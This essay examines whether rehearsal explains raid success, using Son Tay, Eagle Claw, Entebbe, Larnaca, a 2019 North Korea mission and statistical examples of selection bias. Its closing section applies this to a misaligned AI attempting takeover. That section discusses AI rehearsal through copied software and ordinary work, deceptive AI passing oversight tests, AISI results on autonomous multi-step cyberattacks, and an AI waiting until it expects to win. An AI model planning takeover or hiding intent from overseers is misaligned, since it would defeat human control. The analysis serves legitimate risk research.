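An earlier decision could have preserved more spare capacity. After the first dust cloud, the helicopter leader landed and used a special radio to tell the task force commander about the dust. He said he thought they could continue, and the commander told him to do so. Neither had a fixed limit on visibility or delay to guide that decision. The rest of the formation could not hear the conversation, and the leader did not know which helicopters were still flying.

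The Holloway group wanted firm limits on weather and delay, and a leader who could turn the whole flight back if too few helicopters remained. Such limits can make a force give up when it might have succeeded, so they make most sense when another attempt is possible. Here the force might have tried again on a later night, before shorter nights and hotter weather made the plan harder.

Some operations cannot safely turn back once they begin. The gliders attacking Eben Emael could not return to their airfield after their tow aircraft released them. At Saint-Nazaire, turning *Campbeltown* round in the river under fire might have been more dangerous than continuing towards the dock. Such a force needs all its spare capacity with it or already on the way.

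Planners should put the decisive checks at points where a force can still turn back without serious consequences. Eagle Claw's minimum of six helicopters applied at Desert One, but Iranians had already seen the force by the time anyone could count the helicopters there. Brief secure radio reports during the flight could have provided a count earlier, while the helicopters were still over empty desert.

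## How much of the success these factors explain

Rehearsal clearly helped the raiders at Son Tay and Abbottabad, and the Holloway group thought a full rehearsal would have exposed some of Eagle Claw's problems. Showing that rehearsal explains why some raids work the first time, however, requires comparing them with raids that failed. If the forces that failed rehearsed just as much, knowing that a force had rehearsed would not help predict whether its raid would work.

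### Rehearsed successes and rehearsed failures

Suppose a historian has complete records of 100 raids, of which 60 succeeded and 40 failed. The forces had rehearsed for 90 per cent of the successes and 90 per cent of the failures. These figures are invented.

| Invented figures | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsed | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| Not rehearsed | 6 | 4 | 60% |

Raids with and without rehearsal succeeded at the same rate, although nine out of ten of the 60 successes followed a rehearsal. Most readers of a book about only the successes would take the nine-in-ten figure as strong evidence that rehearsal works. Comparing the success rates requires data on failures, which books about famous raids mostly leave out.

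Even complete records can understate the value of rehearsal, because forces have the most reason to rehearse for hard targets. Suppose rehearsal raises the chance of success from 40 to 60 per cent against hard targets, and from 80 to 90 per cent against easy ones. A force attacks 100 targets of each kind and rehearses for 90 of the hard ones but only 10 of the easy ones. It then succeeds in 63 of its 100 rehearsed raids and 76 of its 100 unrehearsed raids. These totals make rehearsal look harmful, even though it helped against both kinds of target.

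The bias can also work in the opposite direction and make rehearsal look more important than it was. A force with several weeks to rehearse usually also has several weeks to watch the target and wait for good weather. If its raid succeeds, analysts may credit rehearsal for a success that was due to better photographs of the target or better weather.

### McRaven's eight cases

McRaven built his theory on Eben Emael, Alexandria, Saint-Nazaire, Gran Sasso, Cabanatuan, Son Tay, Entebbe and the 1943 British midget submarine attack on the battleship *Tirpitz*. Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025) praises the depth of these studies, which draw on official reports and interviews with planners and participants. It also points out that McRaven did not study only successes, since he included Son Tay.

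The mixed outcomes are useful because Son Tay supports McRaven's statement that relative superiority is not sufficient for success, and Saint-Nazaire gives some idea of the losses a complicated plan can cause. But in all eight cases at least some of the attackers reached the target and did part of what they had come to do. McRaven has no case of a force that turned back on the way, like the one at Desert One, or that the defenders destroyed on arrival. So the eight cases can't show whether his principles distinguish successful raids from failed ones, because raids that failed in those ways might have followed them just as closely.

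A single success without a factor shows that the factor isn't necessary. Entebbe and the rescue in Iran, for example, are counterexamples to the claim that a raid needs weeks of specific rehearsal. However, a factor present in every success may not have contributed to any of them, since it may be just as common in failures.

According to the review, the principles may sound too deterministic and leave too little room for luck, better technology and enemy mistakes. McRaven's reliance on interviews may add to this problem, because people who took part in a successful raid know how hard they trained but may be unaware that a guard nearly raised the alarm.

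Schroden makes fun of special operations theorists in general for choosing cases that favor their theories. In his mock template for a paper in the field, the author applies the new theory to cases "hand-picked to illustrate the utility and superiority of the new theory". Schroden then applies his own theory to the bin Laden raid.

### A rehearsed mission to North Korea

Studies can include only the failures their authors know about. For example, the New York Times reported in September 2025 that American commandos had gone to North Korea in early 2019 to plant a device for listening to Kim Jong Un's communications. They killed two or three unarmed people in a small boat and left without planting the device.

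David Philipps, who wrote the New York Times article with Matthew Cole, described the mission in NPR's *'New York Times' investigates Navy SEAL mission in North Korea* (2025). Their account is well sourced, with about two dozen anonymous sources, but NPR had not confirmed it. The government has not publicly confirmed it either. President Trump, who approved the mission according to the Times, said he knew nothing about it, and the Defense Department declined to comment to Task & Purpose for *SEAL Team 6 infiltrated North Korea in a mission gone wrong*.

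The men belonged to the same squadron of SEAL Team 6 that had killed bin Laden. In Amanpour and Company's *Inside the Secret SEAL Team 6 Mission to North Korea* (2025), Cole says that planning and rehearsal went on for months in late 2018. A nuclear-powered submarine released two mini-submarines, which were open to the water, so the SEALs wore heated suits for the two-hour ride. They stopped 100 to 200 yards from the shore. One mini-submarine overshot its position and had to turn around.

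The SEALs expected the area to be empty and did not notice the boat. No aircraft could send them pictures from overhead, which had been routine in Iraq and Afghanistan. According to AFP's *US Navy SEALs botched secret 2019 mission in North Korea* (2025), the boat approached the mini-submarines, its crew carrying flashlights, and one person jumped into the water. The senior enlisted SEAL on the shore thought the North Koreans had discovered the mission. He opened fire, and the others followed. They found no guns or uniforms on the boat, and the dead had apparently been diving for shellfish. The SEALs called the large submarine closer and escaped.

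Cole says the SEALs had strict orders to abort if they met anyone, so the planners had considered an encounter. But this encounter happened beside the craft the men needed to leave, and Philipps says they did not know what to do. If the rehearsals had assumed an empty shore, extra practice would have made the men faster at getting ashore without preparing them to meet a boat.

Practice may also have failed to prevent a mistake in execution. Cole describes a theory that the mini-submarine attracted the boat when its engines disturbed the shallow water during a turn. The theory is hard to check because the military investigators had no video and relied on the accounts of the six to eight SEALs who were there. The military reviews found the killings justified, and Cole summarises their conclusion as a series of unfortunate events. That may be fair to the men, but it doesn't show whether a different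 rehearsal would have prevented the failure.

### What secrecy does to the evidence

Philipps notes that the public heard about the bin Laden raid very quickly but might never have heard about the one in North Korea. He says the Trump administration did not inform the congressional leaders who oversee such missions, but the Biden administration later did. FOX6's *NY Times defends report about failed SEAL Team 6 mission* quotes Times editor Patrick Healy, who said officials had discussed the mission because such operations are "exceptionally vulnerable to failure" and often face little public accountability.

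Those officials took a risk by talking. The New York Times said in August 2026 that prosecutors had demanded Cole's testimony and more than two years of his notes (Reuters, *US Justice Department subpoenas New York Times freelancer over North Korea story*). The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker describes the demand as an effort to make him reveal his sources.

Sometimes the public learns of a failure but receives a false account of it. Cole cites a 2010 rescue attempt in Afghanistan in which SEALs accidentally killed the British hostage. He says they lied about how she died, and President Obama later had to correct what the Americans had told the British government. A researcher relying on the first announcement would have recorded the wrong cause.

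Hidden failures make raids in general look more successful than they are. Suppose the public hears about all 60 successes in the invented table but only a quarter of the 40 failures. The success rate then appears to be 86 per cent instead of 60. If governments hide rehearsed and unrehearsed failures equally often, both groups appear to succeed 86 per cent of the time, so comparing them still correctly shows no difference.

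Comparing the success rates of rehearsed and unrehearsed operations is misleading if rehearsed failures are easier to hide, and they may well be. A force usually has months to rehearse when its own government chooses the time and place, and the government can often deny such missions. Rescues at short notice tend to follow hijackings or shootdowns that journalists are already covering. If both kinds of operation succeeded 60 per cent of the time, but the public heard about only a quarter of the rehearsed failures and everything else, rehearsed operations would appear to succeed 86 per cent of the time. Rehearsal would then seem to add 26 percentage points even though it had no effect.

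Secrecy can hide successes too. The Times also revealed that SEALs had entered North Korea in 2005. If the listening device had worked in 2019, the government would have had good reason to keep it secret. The public record is therefore probably most misleading about raids whose success a government wants to announce, such as hostage rescues and the capture of wanted men.

### Larnaca, in front of witnesses

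The Egyptian raid on Larnaca airport in Cyprus in February 1978 was impossible to hide. On a Saturday, two Palestinian gunmen in a Nicosia hotel killed Youssef Sebai, a newspaper editor and friend of the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. They took hostages, flew out on a Cypriot airliner and returned when other countries would not let them land. Sadat sent commandos, who attacked on Sunday evening. The commandos had about a day to prepare, so any rehearsal for this target must have been short.

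Time's *Murder and Massacre on Cyprus* reports that the attack began when a jeep carrying four men drove out of the Egyptian transport aircraft and raced towards the airliner, 800 yards away. The men fired nearly all the way. The other commandos followed on foot so slowly that a Western military observer thought they were a diversion. Cypriot national guardsmen then opened fire on the Egyptians. The battle lasted 50 minutes, killed 15 of the commandos and destroyed their aircraft. The hijackers did not fire, and they surrendered afterwards.

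*Disaster of Egypt’s Rescue Mission in Cyprus Due to Serious Flaws* (JTA, 1978) says that Israeli experts, relying on press reports, blamed poor intelligence, poor coordination and the loss of surprise. They thought the Egyptians didn't know that the hijackers had already agreed to give up and free the hostages. In Time's account, the Egyptian commander attacked because he had correctly worked out that the Cypriots were about to let the killers go. The Cypriot president, Spyros Kyprianou, had already refused to let the Egyptians act. If Time is right, the commander understood the negotiations well enough but misjudged how the Cypriots would respond to an attack.

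Larnaca is only weak evidence that rehearsal matters, because the raid would probably have failed even if the Egyptian commandos had practised for a month. More practice might have got them across the tarmac faster, but it would not have persuaded Kyprianou to allow the raid. West German commandos had the full cooperation of the Somali government when they freed hostages at Mogadishu in 1977, but the Egyptians had no such help from Cyprus. They also did not have the advantage of facing soldiers like the Ugandans at Entebbe, whom JTA's sources considered ill-trained.

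### How often do such raids succeed?

A base rate is the share of all attempts of a certain kind that succeed, so it depends on how success is defined. If success means that the hostages survived, the Larnaca raid was a success, even though it did not free them. A stricter definition might count a rescue as a failure if any hostage died, but then Entebbe would be a failure. Asking governments would not resolve the question, because the Egyptian government welcomed its commandos home from Larnaca as heroes.

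Kocak (2007) used a statistical model to estimate the probability that hostages held by terrorists would be killed. After allowing for the length of the incident and the number of hostages, the probability was 31 per cent when the authorities chose a shootout and 1 per cent when they negotiated. Authorities often attack because talks have failed or because they expect the captors to start killing, and neither the length of an incident nor the number of hostages measures how dangerous the captors are. The estimates therefore don't show that attacking itself makes deaths 31 times as likely.

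The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, reports that the success rate of hostage rescues has risen. It attributes this partly to the creation of US Special Operations Command in 1987, which it says eliminated the coordination problems behind Eagle Claw, and partly to information technology that makes hostages easier to find. It adds that the outcome of each rescue still depends heavily on chance and on the decisions of individual captors and rescuers. The rate could also have risen because leaders became better at turning down doubtful missions.

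The record of American rescue efforts in the Vietnam War depends on whether one counts only prisoners or also people evading capture. The US military set up the Joint Personnel Recovery Center in September 1966. According to ARSOF History, its task was to coordinate the rescue of both groups after ordinary search and rescue had ended. The centre apparently never recovered an American prisoner of war, but in 1972 its commander organised the successful ground rescue of Iceal Hambleton, an airman who had avoided capture. Calculating a useful failure rate for prisoner rescues would require counting the raids and finding out how many reached a camp that still held prisoners.

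Night raids in Iraq and Afghanistan were far more numerous, but the share that found their target would mainly measure the quality of the intelligence. A team can carry out a raid well and still miss its target because it was sent to the wrong house. Commanders could raise this share by waiting for better information, even if their teams' skill stayed the same.

Reliably estimating the base rate of success for one-shot raids would require a list of every mission that governments approved, including the ones they kept secret and the ones that turned back. Outsiders can't compile that list while governments conceal their failures.

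### Eight operations compared

There is no proper dataset, so the best available check is to add the North Korea and Larnaca operations to the six main ones and see whether the forces that succeeded had rehearsed more than those that failed.

| Operation | Rehearsal for the target | Something the force got wrong or did not know | Achieved its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son Tay, 1970 | Extensive | The prisoners had left | No |
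| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Extensive | How much lift the helicopter would have | Yes |
| North Korea, 2019 | Extensive | A boat was near the landing place | No |
| Capture of Maduro, 2026 | Extensive | Nothing serious that officials disclosed | Yes |
| Entebbe, 1976 | One night | How to get past the sentries quietly | Yes |
| Larnaca, 1978 | A day at most | The Cypriots would fight | No |
| Eagle Claw, 1980 | Separate parts only | Dust on the helicopters' route | No |
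| Iran rescue, 2026 | Little | The landing ground was too soft | Yes |

Two of the four extensively rehearsed operations achieved their purpose, and so did two of the other four. These equal rates resemble those in the invented table, but they don't show that rehearsal is useless. With two successes in four attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 93 per cent. These are also well-known operations, not a random sample. If the table counted operations as successes for being well executed rather than for achieving their purpose, Son Tay would become a success, and three of the four rehearsed operations would have succeeded, against two of the other four.

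At least seven of the eight forces were wrong about something important, including three of the four that succeeded. At Abbottabad and in Iran, the force could replace what it had lost and continue. At Entebbe, the men could still run for the terminal after gunfire had given them away. At Son Tay, the prisoners were no longer in the camp, so the rescue would have failed even with a spare helicopter or a change of plan.

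The best evidence for rehearsal comes from what happened during individual raids. At Son Tay, the pilots and soldiers switched to a plan they had practised for a missing helicopter, and it worked within minutes. This is hard to explain without giving rehearsal some of the credit, however selectively historians have chosen their cases. But we can't use this kind of evidence to estimate how many other raids rehearsal would have kept from failing.

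### The rivals to rehearsal

In *Handfuls of Heroes on Desperate Ventures*, the strategist Colin Gray (1999) lists many other conditions that favour success, in eleven groups that range from political support at home to an enemy with weaknesses that raiders can exploit. He says nobody can specify conditions that guarantee success or failure. Many of the conditions depend on one another, and a force can sometimes make up for lacking one by having more of another.

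Gray's tactical requirements include good leaders, timely intelligence, secrecy, highly trained people and simple plans that can tolerate faults. He also wants some of a mission's leaders to help plan it. He does not list rehearsal by name, though training covers part of it.

His refusal to offer a formula is sensible, because eleven kinds of condition, each present or absent, can combine in 2,048 ways, and there are too few well-documented raids to test them all. But the lack of a formula also makes his account hard to refute, since he can explain almost any surprising success by saying that one condition made up for the lack of another.

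Intelligence is probably the strongest alternative to rehearsal as an explanation of why raids achieve their purpose. Gray considers it, along with tactical surprise, close to absolutely necessary. But people tend to judge intelligence by how the raid turned out. Before the raid on Abbottabad, officials disagreed widely about how likely bin Laden was to be there. If the house had belonged to somebody else, historians would now describe the same evidence as an intelligence failure. A fair test would have to rate the evidence before anyone knew the result.

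Gray also thinks that the long planning for the Son Tay raid allowed its intelligence to go out of date. The rehearsals weren't the cause, since the prisoners had already left when training began. But when a target moves often, each extra week of practice could do more harm than good.

Careful selection of people is harder to assess because almost every force in the table consisted of picked troops, and a factor they shared can't explain why some of them failed. The squadron that killed bin Laden in 2011 also carried out the failed North Korea mission in 2019, though many of its members had probably been replaced by then. Picked troops were evidently not enough to make the second mission succeed, but ordinary soldiers might have done worse in either raid.

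Weak defenders explain part of the difference between Entebbe and Larnaca. Both forces landed a transport aircraft at a foreign airport and sent vehicles towards the hostages. The Ugandans did not expect the Israelis, while the Egyptians were already arguing with their hosts. Gray writes that the performance a force needs "alters dramatically with the competence of the foe", and he counts an enemy who doesn't learn from mistakes as an advantage. Surprise is also harder to achieve when a force repeats its methods, and Gray criticises British commandos in 1940–42 and Israeli special forces in 1968–69 for repeating themselves unimaginatively. JTA's sources thought Entebbe had succeeded partly because it was the first raid of its kind.

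Large resources help if the force can use them at the right moment. According to Task & Purpose, the planners of the North Korea mission had ships and extra troops in reserve, but bringing these close to shore could have started the crisis the planners were trying to avoid. Gray gives the example of the French in Indochina, who could put raiders deep into enemy territory but had no long-range helicopters to bring them out quickly.

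Luck must explain part of the record of famous successes. Suppose a government launches 20 independent raids, each with a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least four succeed is about 89 per cent. Four successes would fill half of a book with eight cases, and the planners of those raids would all seem competent.

On this evidence, rehearsal probably explains a good deal of how smoothly complicated raids run, especially when several teams must coordinate within seconds. It explains much less of whether the raids achieve their purpose, which seems to depend more on intelligence and what the defenders do.

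### Raids that never took place

Leaders cancel some raids before launch, which can raise the success rate without making any force better. Suppose planners propose 100 raids. Half have a 90 per cent chance of success and half have a 30 per cent chance, so launching them all would produce 60 successes on average. If leaders cancel 40 of the 50 weak plans and, by mistake, five of the good ones, the remaining 55 raids would produce between 43 and 44 successes on average, a rate of 79 per cent.

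The leaders have raised the success rate from 60 to 79 per cent, but the number of successes has fallen. Whether this was wise depends on how much harm a failure does. An outsider who saw only the 55 launched raids might attribute the whole improvement to training.

Forces may choose some of their missions themselves. Gray praises the use of SEALs in the Mekong Delta during the Vietnam War because they largely decided what to attempt and how. If they chose well, their results would look better than those of an equally skilled unit that had to do whatever its superiors ordered.

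Rehearsal can also help commanders decide whether to launch. McRaven would not tell President Obama that the bin Laden raid was possible until his men had practised it. If the rehearsals had gone badly, he could have told the president not to launch. Rehearsal may therefore be valuable partly because it stops bad plans. Gray remarks that "it is difficult to learn from what did not happen in history", and books rarely cover cancelled raids.

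Political pressure can work against careful screening. Schroden argues that leaders turn to special operations when both conventional military options and doing nothing seem too risky. A leader in that position might reasonably approve a raid with a poor chance of success. In 1976, the Israelis could not wait for a better plan once the hijackers' deadline was near. A low success rate among such rescues would therefore not necessarily mean that the planners or soldiers performed poorly.

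### Testing rehearsal on its own

*Special Weapons and Tactics operations* (Avdija, 2018) found that more police training for hostage situations, measured in hours, was associated with a greater likelihood of successful hostage extractions. This is evidence for general practice at a type of task rather than for rehearsing an operation in a particular building. Departments that train more may also have larger budgets or more experienced officers, which could account for part of the difference.

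The clearest test would assign rehearsal at random. An army could do this at a training centre, with other troops playing the defenders. Half the units would spend a day practising the plan on a mock-up, and the other half would spend it on general training or watching the target. Both groups would need equal time because a planner usually has to choose between rehearsal and some other use of the time. Judges who did not know which units had rehearsed would score the attacks.

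Such a trial would need about 200 attacks in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase in success from 80 to 90 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Researchers could use fewer attacks if they measured something more sensitive than success, such as the number of errors or the time each team took to reach the target. But a reduction in errors would be less convincing, since a team can make several small mistakes and still free the hostages.

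Researchers could run a similar test with real consequences in surgery. A surgeon can practise on a simulation built from one patient's scans and then operate on that patient, much as a raiding team practises on a mock-up of its target. A randomised trial could therefore measure what specific rehearsal adds to the skill of surgeons who have done the general procedure many times. The result would apply best to the physical parts of a raid, such as placing a charge or moving through a known building, and poorly to a guard's reaction, because the patient is not trying to defeat the surgeon. It would also depend on how well the simulation matched the patient. In the Abbottabad raid, a helicopter lost lift and crash-landed partly because the compound had solid walls where the mock-up had chain-link fencing.

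Weather delays to real raids might provide a rough experiment on the effect of rehearsal if governments opened their records. Bad weather sometimes holds back a force that is ready to go, and the delay has little to do with the quality of the force or its plan. Researchers could compare raids in which troops rehearsed during a weather delay with similar raids that left on schedule. They would have to account for the extra time the delay gave the target to move.

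## What the raids imply for an AI plan that cannot be rehearsed

Rehearsal may explain only part of why raids succeed, but the successful forces that rehearsed little had other advantages. The Israelis who flew to Entebbe knew how to storm a building and had an account from a witness who had just been inside. The Americans in Iran had practised their method in Wyoming and had other aircraft to replace the two that got stuck. A misaligned AI making its first attempt to take power from people might lack all of these advantages. If so, the attempt would probably fail, and people would learn about the danger while they could still act. How reassuring this is depends on what an AI could use instead of rehearsal.

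### The steps of the argument

1. Raids that worked the first time drew on practised parts, rehearsal for the target, current intelligence and spares, though few had all four.
2. A misaligned AI could not rehearse a seizure of power against the real world.
3. Its first attempt would therefore probably fail.
4. People would recognise the failure and make a second attempt much harder.

The claim about raids is based on the military record, and applying it to AI is an inference. Writers on AI defend or reject the later steps in the argument for other reasons.

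The pseudonymous blogger titotal (2024) makes the most detailed case for expecting an AI's earliest attacks to fail and serve as "warning shots", which alert people to the danger without destroying them. The essay, *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, is named after a video-game player who charged at the enemy before his team was ready. An AI planning a takeover would have to decide how and when to attack, and both decisions depend on how people all over the world would respond. It could learn much of this only from large experiments, which might give it away.

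Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects advanced AI to kill everyone unless the world changes course, agrees that there would be no trial runs but draws a different conclusion. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he considers an AI that has to do something enormous and unprecedented for its developers. It would not get a thousand failed tries, he says, "because people will notice". He concludes that any system capable of such a task must be able to apply what it learned in safe, inexpensive practice to a situation it has never faced. It could use the same ability against people, so the lack of a rehearsal would do little to protect them.

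Yudkowsky's main point about first attempts is that developers must get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a mistake with a sufficiently dangerous system would leave nobody alive to correct it. In the argument from raids, the AI would also have a first critical try. Both sides would be doing something new, and the result would depend on which had prepared better.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think things would go wrong for the AI much earlier. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a system must perform reliably in less critical work before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. They imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. On this view, most failures would be small and early,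 and a misaligned system would rarely get far enough to attempt anything like a raid.

The weakest step in the argument is from "no rehearsal" to "probable failure". Entebbe and the Iran rescue succeeded with very little rehearsal for the target, so the lack of it is not enough to make failure likely. For the argument to hold, an AI would have to lack several things at once. McRaven's raiders also had the support of a state, which an AI acting against its developers would not have at first. But the AI might already be working inside the organisations it was acting against, and know their routines as well as Muki Betser knew the habits of Ugandan soldiers.

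### Practising on an exact copy

A planner can sometimes practise on a perfect replica. Yudkowsky's example of fast learning is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. Its practice games had the same board and rules as a real match, so everything it learned applied there too. The Son Tay raiders rehearsed on a far less exact replica, with walls made of cloth.

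Ordinary software can also be copied exactly. Two copies given the same inputs and settings will normally do the same thing, so a success against one is good evidence about the other. This gives an AI an advantage over human raiders and weakens the claim that it could not rehearse at all.

However, a working computer system includes its software, settings and data, the machines connected to it, and the people who maintain it. A planner who copied the software but guessed the rest would be in the same position as the builders who used chain-link fencing in place of bin Laden's walls.

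The planner also needs a way to find errors in the simulation. AlphaZero did not need one, because people invented the rules of Go and can write them down completely. For anything else, the planner has to compare the simulation with reality, which means looking at the target or trying something on it. The Son Tay planners faced a similar conflict between rehearsal and secrecy, and a monitored AI would face it every time it checked its assumptions.

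### Practice in ordinary work

A misaligned AI could have practised many parts of a plan through ordinary work, before it had a plan. People already ask AI systems to write software, find security flaws, run long projects and negotiate by email. At Entebbe, a soldier who joined the assault team during the flight needed only a sketch of the building, because he already had the other skills the job required. Similarly, an AI with general skills might need to learn very little about its specific target.

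Narayanan and Kapoor see the slow path to responsibility as a way to filter out bad systems. But a system that behaved well because it was waiting for an opportunity would pass the same tests as a trustworthy one, and it would get better at the work along the way. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some deception has already appeared in leading models, but they regard it as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. Whether the slow path filters out a deceptive system therefore depends on how good those methods become.

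Many copies of an AI could also gain experience far faster than one person. McRaven needed years to be exposed to about 10,000 missions, while 10,000 copies of a model could each finish a task in the same afternoon. But the copies do not automatically learn from one another. Somebody has to train a later version on their records, or the copies need a way to share what they found. Later copies could then know about faults so rare that a single copy would be unlikely to encounter them.

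Most of this experience would come from work in which nobody was trying to stop the AI, so it would prepare the AI for accidents, such as a crashed program or a missing file, much better than for opponents. The American exercise in Wyoming had the same limitation.

Extra copies of an AI also give little protection against a mistake they all share. Suppose ten copies each try something that has a 60 per cent chance of working. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is above 99.9 per cent. If they would all fail for the same reason, such as a false belief about how an official will react, the chance stays at 60 per cent. Identical systems trained on identical data seem especially likely to share false beliefs. The helicopters flying to Desert One had the same problem in the dust.

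### Predicting people

Nobody can copy a government or a public and run it a thousand times. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that even a mind with unlimited computing power could not predict some things it would want to know, because some systems are chaotic. Small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially, so the original measurement soon loses most of its value for prediction. Weather forecasts are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they are worse than a guess from historical averages.

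Pinball shows that better measurement helps little. The uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold at each bounce, according to *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence*, so an error of a thousandth of a millimetre becomes nearly eight centimetres after seven bounces. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more accurately would let a player predict only about four more bounces.

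Heninger and Johnson think it likely that chaos in the brain makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate. They describe the extent of chaos's effect on the brain as a whole as partly unsolved. The raids suggest a simpler difficulty, that people can misjudge what others will do even without chaos. Two men who knew Ugandan soldiers well disagreed about what the sentry at Entebbe would do.

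*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts these limits but denies that they would stop a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, from outsmarting humanity and taking over. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's article suggests one reason: a capable planner would choose plans that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things. Raiders have made such plans. Plan Green at Son Tay, for example, applied no matter why a helicopter was missing.

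A planner can also rely on averages. Heninger and Johnson say that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable when individual events do not. An AI might have no idea which of a hundred people would believe a false message but be fairly sure that some of them would. Averages would help most with actions that people have already seen many times, since the planner could look up how they usually respond. They would help much less with an AI's attempt to seize power, because there are no earlier cases to average. Heninger and Johnson also describe systems whose statistics change unpredictably, and a society that has just discovered a new kind of attack could easily be one.

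Another way to rely less on prediction is to control the outcome. A comment on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, a companion article, argues that the better somebody can control outcomes, the less they need accurate long-range forecasts. Once the American force in Caracas had attacked the air defences, it did not have to predict what they would do. It could attack them because the United States already had the aircraft. An AI making its first bid for power would still be trying to acquire that kind of control, so it would have to rely mostly on prediction early in its plan.

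Narayanan and Kapoor go further and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think geopolitical events depend so much on chance that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of accuracy. The forecasting half of this prediction now looks doubtful. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that some developers say their AI forecasters have beaten prediction markets by wide margins, and he believes them.

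Even the best forecaster available can still be wrong about one particular plan. A trader can make money over hundreds of questions by being right slightly more often than other traders. But if a plan depends on five independent predictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent. Forecasters can also adjust their methods after seeing how their questions turned out, and nobody has data like that on how governments respond to an AI takeover.

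### Long attacks on simulated networks

The best public evidence on whether AI systems can carry out long hostile plans comes from computer security. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, published new results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The institute tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps.

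A late version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete another range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

If the 32 steps were independent and a model had only one try at each, Mythos Preview's 60 per cent success rate would mean that it completed each step about 98.4 per cent of the time. GPT-5.5's per-step rate would be about 96.3 per cent. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for Mythos Preview's success rate on the whole attack runs from about 26 to 88 per cent. Even the lower end implies a success rate of about 96 per cent per step.

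But these models probably got more than one try at many of the steps. AISI let them use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and thought that an even larger budget would improve the results. With that many tokens, an attacker can try something, see it fail and try something else. The table shows how much lower the chance of success on the first try could be, assuming that every try at a step has the same independent chance of working.

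| Tries allowed at each step | Success per try needed to complete 60% of attacks | Attacks the same model would complete with one try per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 60% |
| 2 | 87.4% | About 1% |
| 3 | 74.9% | About 0.01% |

A model that needed even one retry at each step would almost never complete all 32 steps without retries. Failed tries had no consequences in the test because the networks were undefended. Against an attentive security team, any failed try might raise the alarm. The test is therefore more like a rehearsal, where a step can be repeated, than a raid.

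AISI also used small networks and gave the models a foothold in them at the start. It says its results do not show how these abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems, and it plans to add active defences to its tests.

Its figures give a rough measure of how success rates change as a test becomes more realistic. AISI has a separate set of single tasks, six of which would take a human expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time with a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time under the same limit, and the sixth every time without it. On the ranges, the two models' success rates fell to between 30 and 60 per cent, even with up to forty times as many tokens.

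Some of this drop is expected because the chain is longer, and both kinds of test are simulations. But near-perfect scores on the parts did not produce a near-perfect score on the combination, even with no defenders. A real network would have defenders, and nobody has published a comparable success rate against them.

### Half the time is not good enough for a raid

Many reports of AI progress use a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At a 50 per cent time horizon, the model fails half the time. This measure is useful for tracking progress, but 50 per cent reliability is much too low for anyone who gets only one attempt.

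Suppose a model has the same chance of making a fatal error in every hour of work, and completes ten-hour tasks half the time. It would then complete tasks of about 3.2 hours 80 per cent of the time. Tasks would have to be shorter than nine minutes for it to complete 99 per cent of them. Real models don't fail this evenly, so the differences between these task lengths may be larger or smaller in practice.

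Reliability on tasks of a given length is also improving quickly. METR, a research non-profit, measures time horizons on software tasks, and AISI calculates from its results that the 80 per cent horizon has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. At that rate, under the simple model above, the 80 per cent horizon would reach the length of today's 50 per cent horizon in about seven months, and the 99 per cent horizon would reach it in a little over two years. AISI's own estimate in November 2025 gave the same doubling time for its cyber tasks at 50 and 80 per cent reliability, which suggests that the two horizons were growing at the same rate.

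Small improvements in the reliability of each step can greatly raise the chance of completing a long chain. Halving the failure rate per step would raise the chance of completing the 32-step attack from 60 to about 77 per cent, and halving it again would raise it to 88 per cent. The Mythos Preview results came from a later version of a model that AISI had already tested, so a jump like this can occur without a new release. Developers have also released newer models since May, so 6 out of 10 is not necessarily the upper limit.

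These trends weaken the part of the argument that depends on AI systems making careless errors, but they provide little evidence about the part that depends on people. A longer time horizon means that a model can complete longer tasks of the kind tested, and none of these tests included a population that had just found out what the model was doing.

### Waiting until success looks likely

A capable AI might not attack until it was ready. Yudkowsky writes that an AI would first seriously consider attacking when it "fully expects it can defeat its creators", and that another month's wait would be unlikely to change its mind. If so, the failures that the raid argument predicts would never happen. Human planners also wait, as the Americans did before they captured Maduro.

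titotal replies that such an expectation could be wrong, and that the attack which comes first would tend to come from whichever system was most wrong. The essay supports this with a simple simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for a good chance of winning. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates scatter around it with a standard deviation of two years. Most of them are roughly right, but the most overconfident one attacks after only about 3.8 years in a typical run.

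In another version, developers release better models over five years. The preparation an AI actually needs falls from ten years to one, and the estimates become more accurate. Over 10,000 runs, the first attack usually came too early in this version as well. It came a median of 1.7 years after the start and was premature by a median of 7.6 years.

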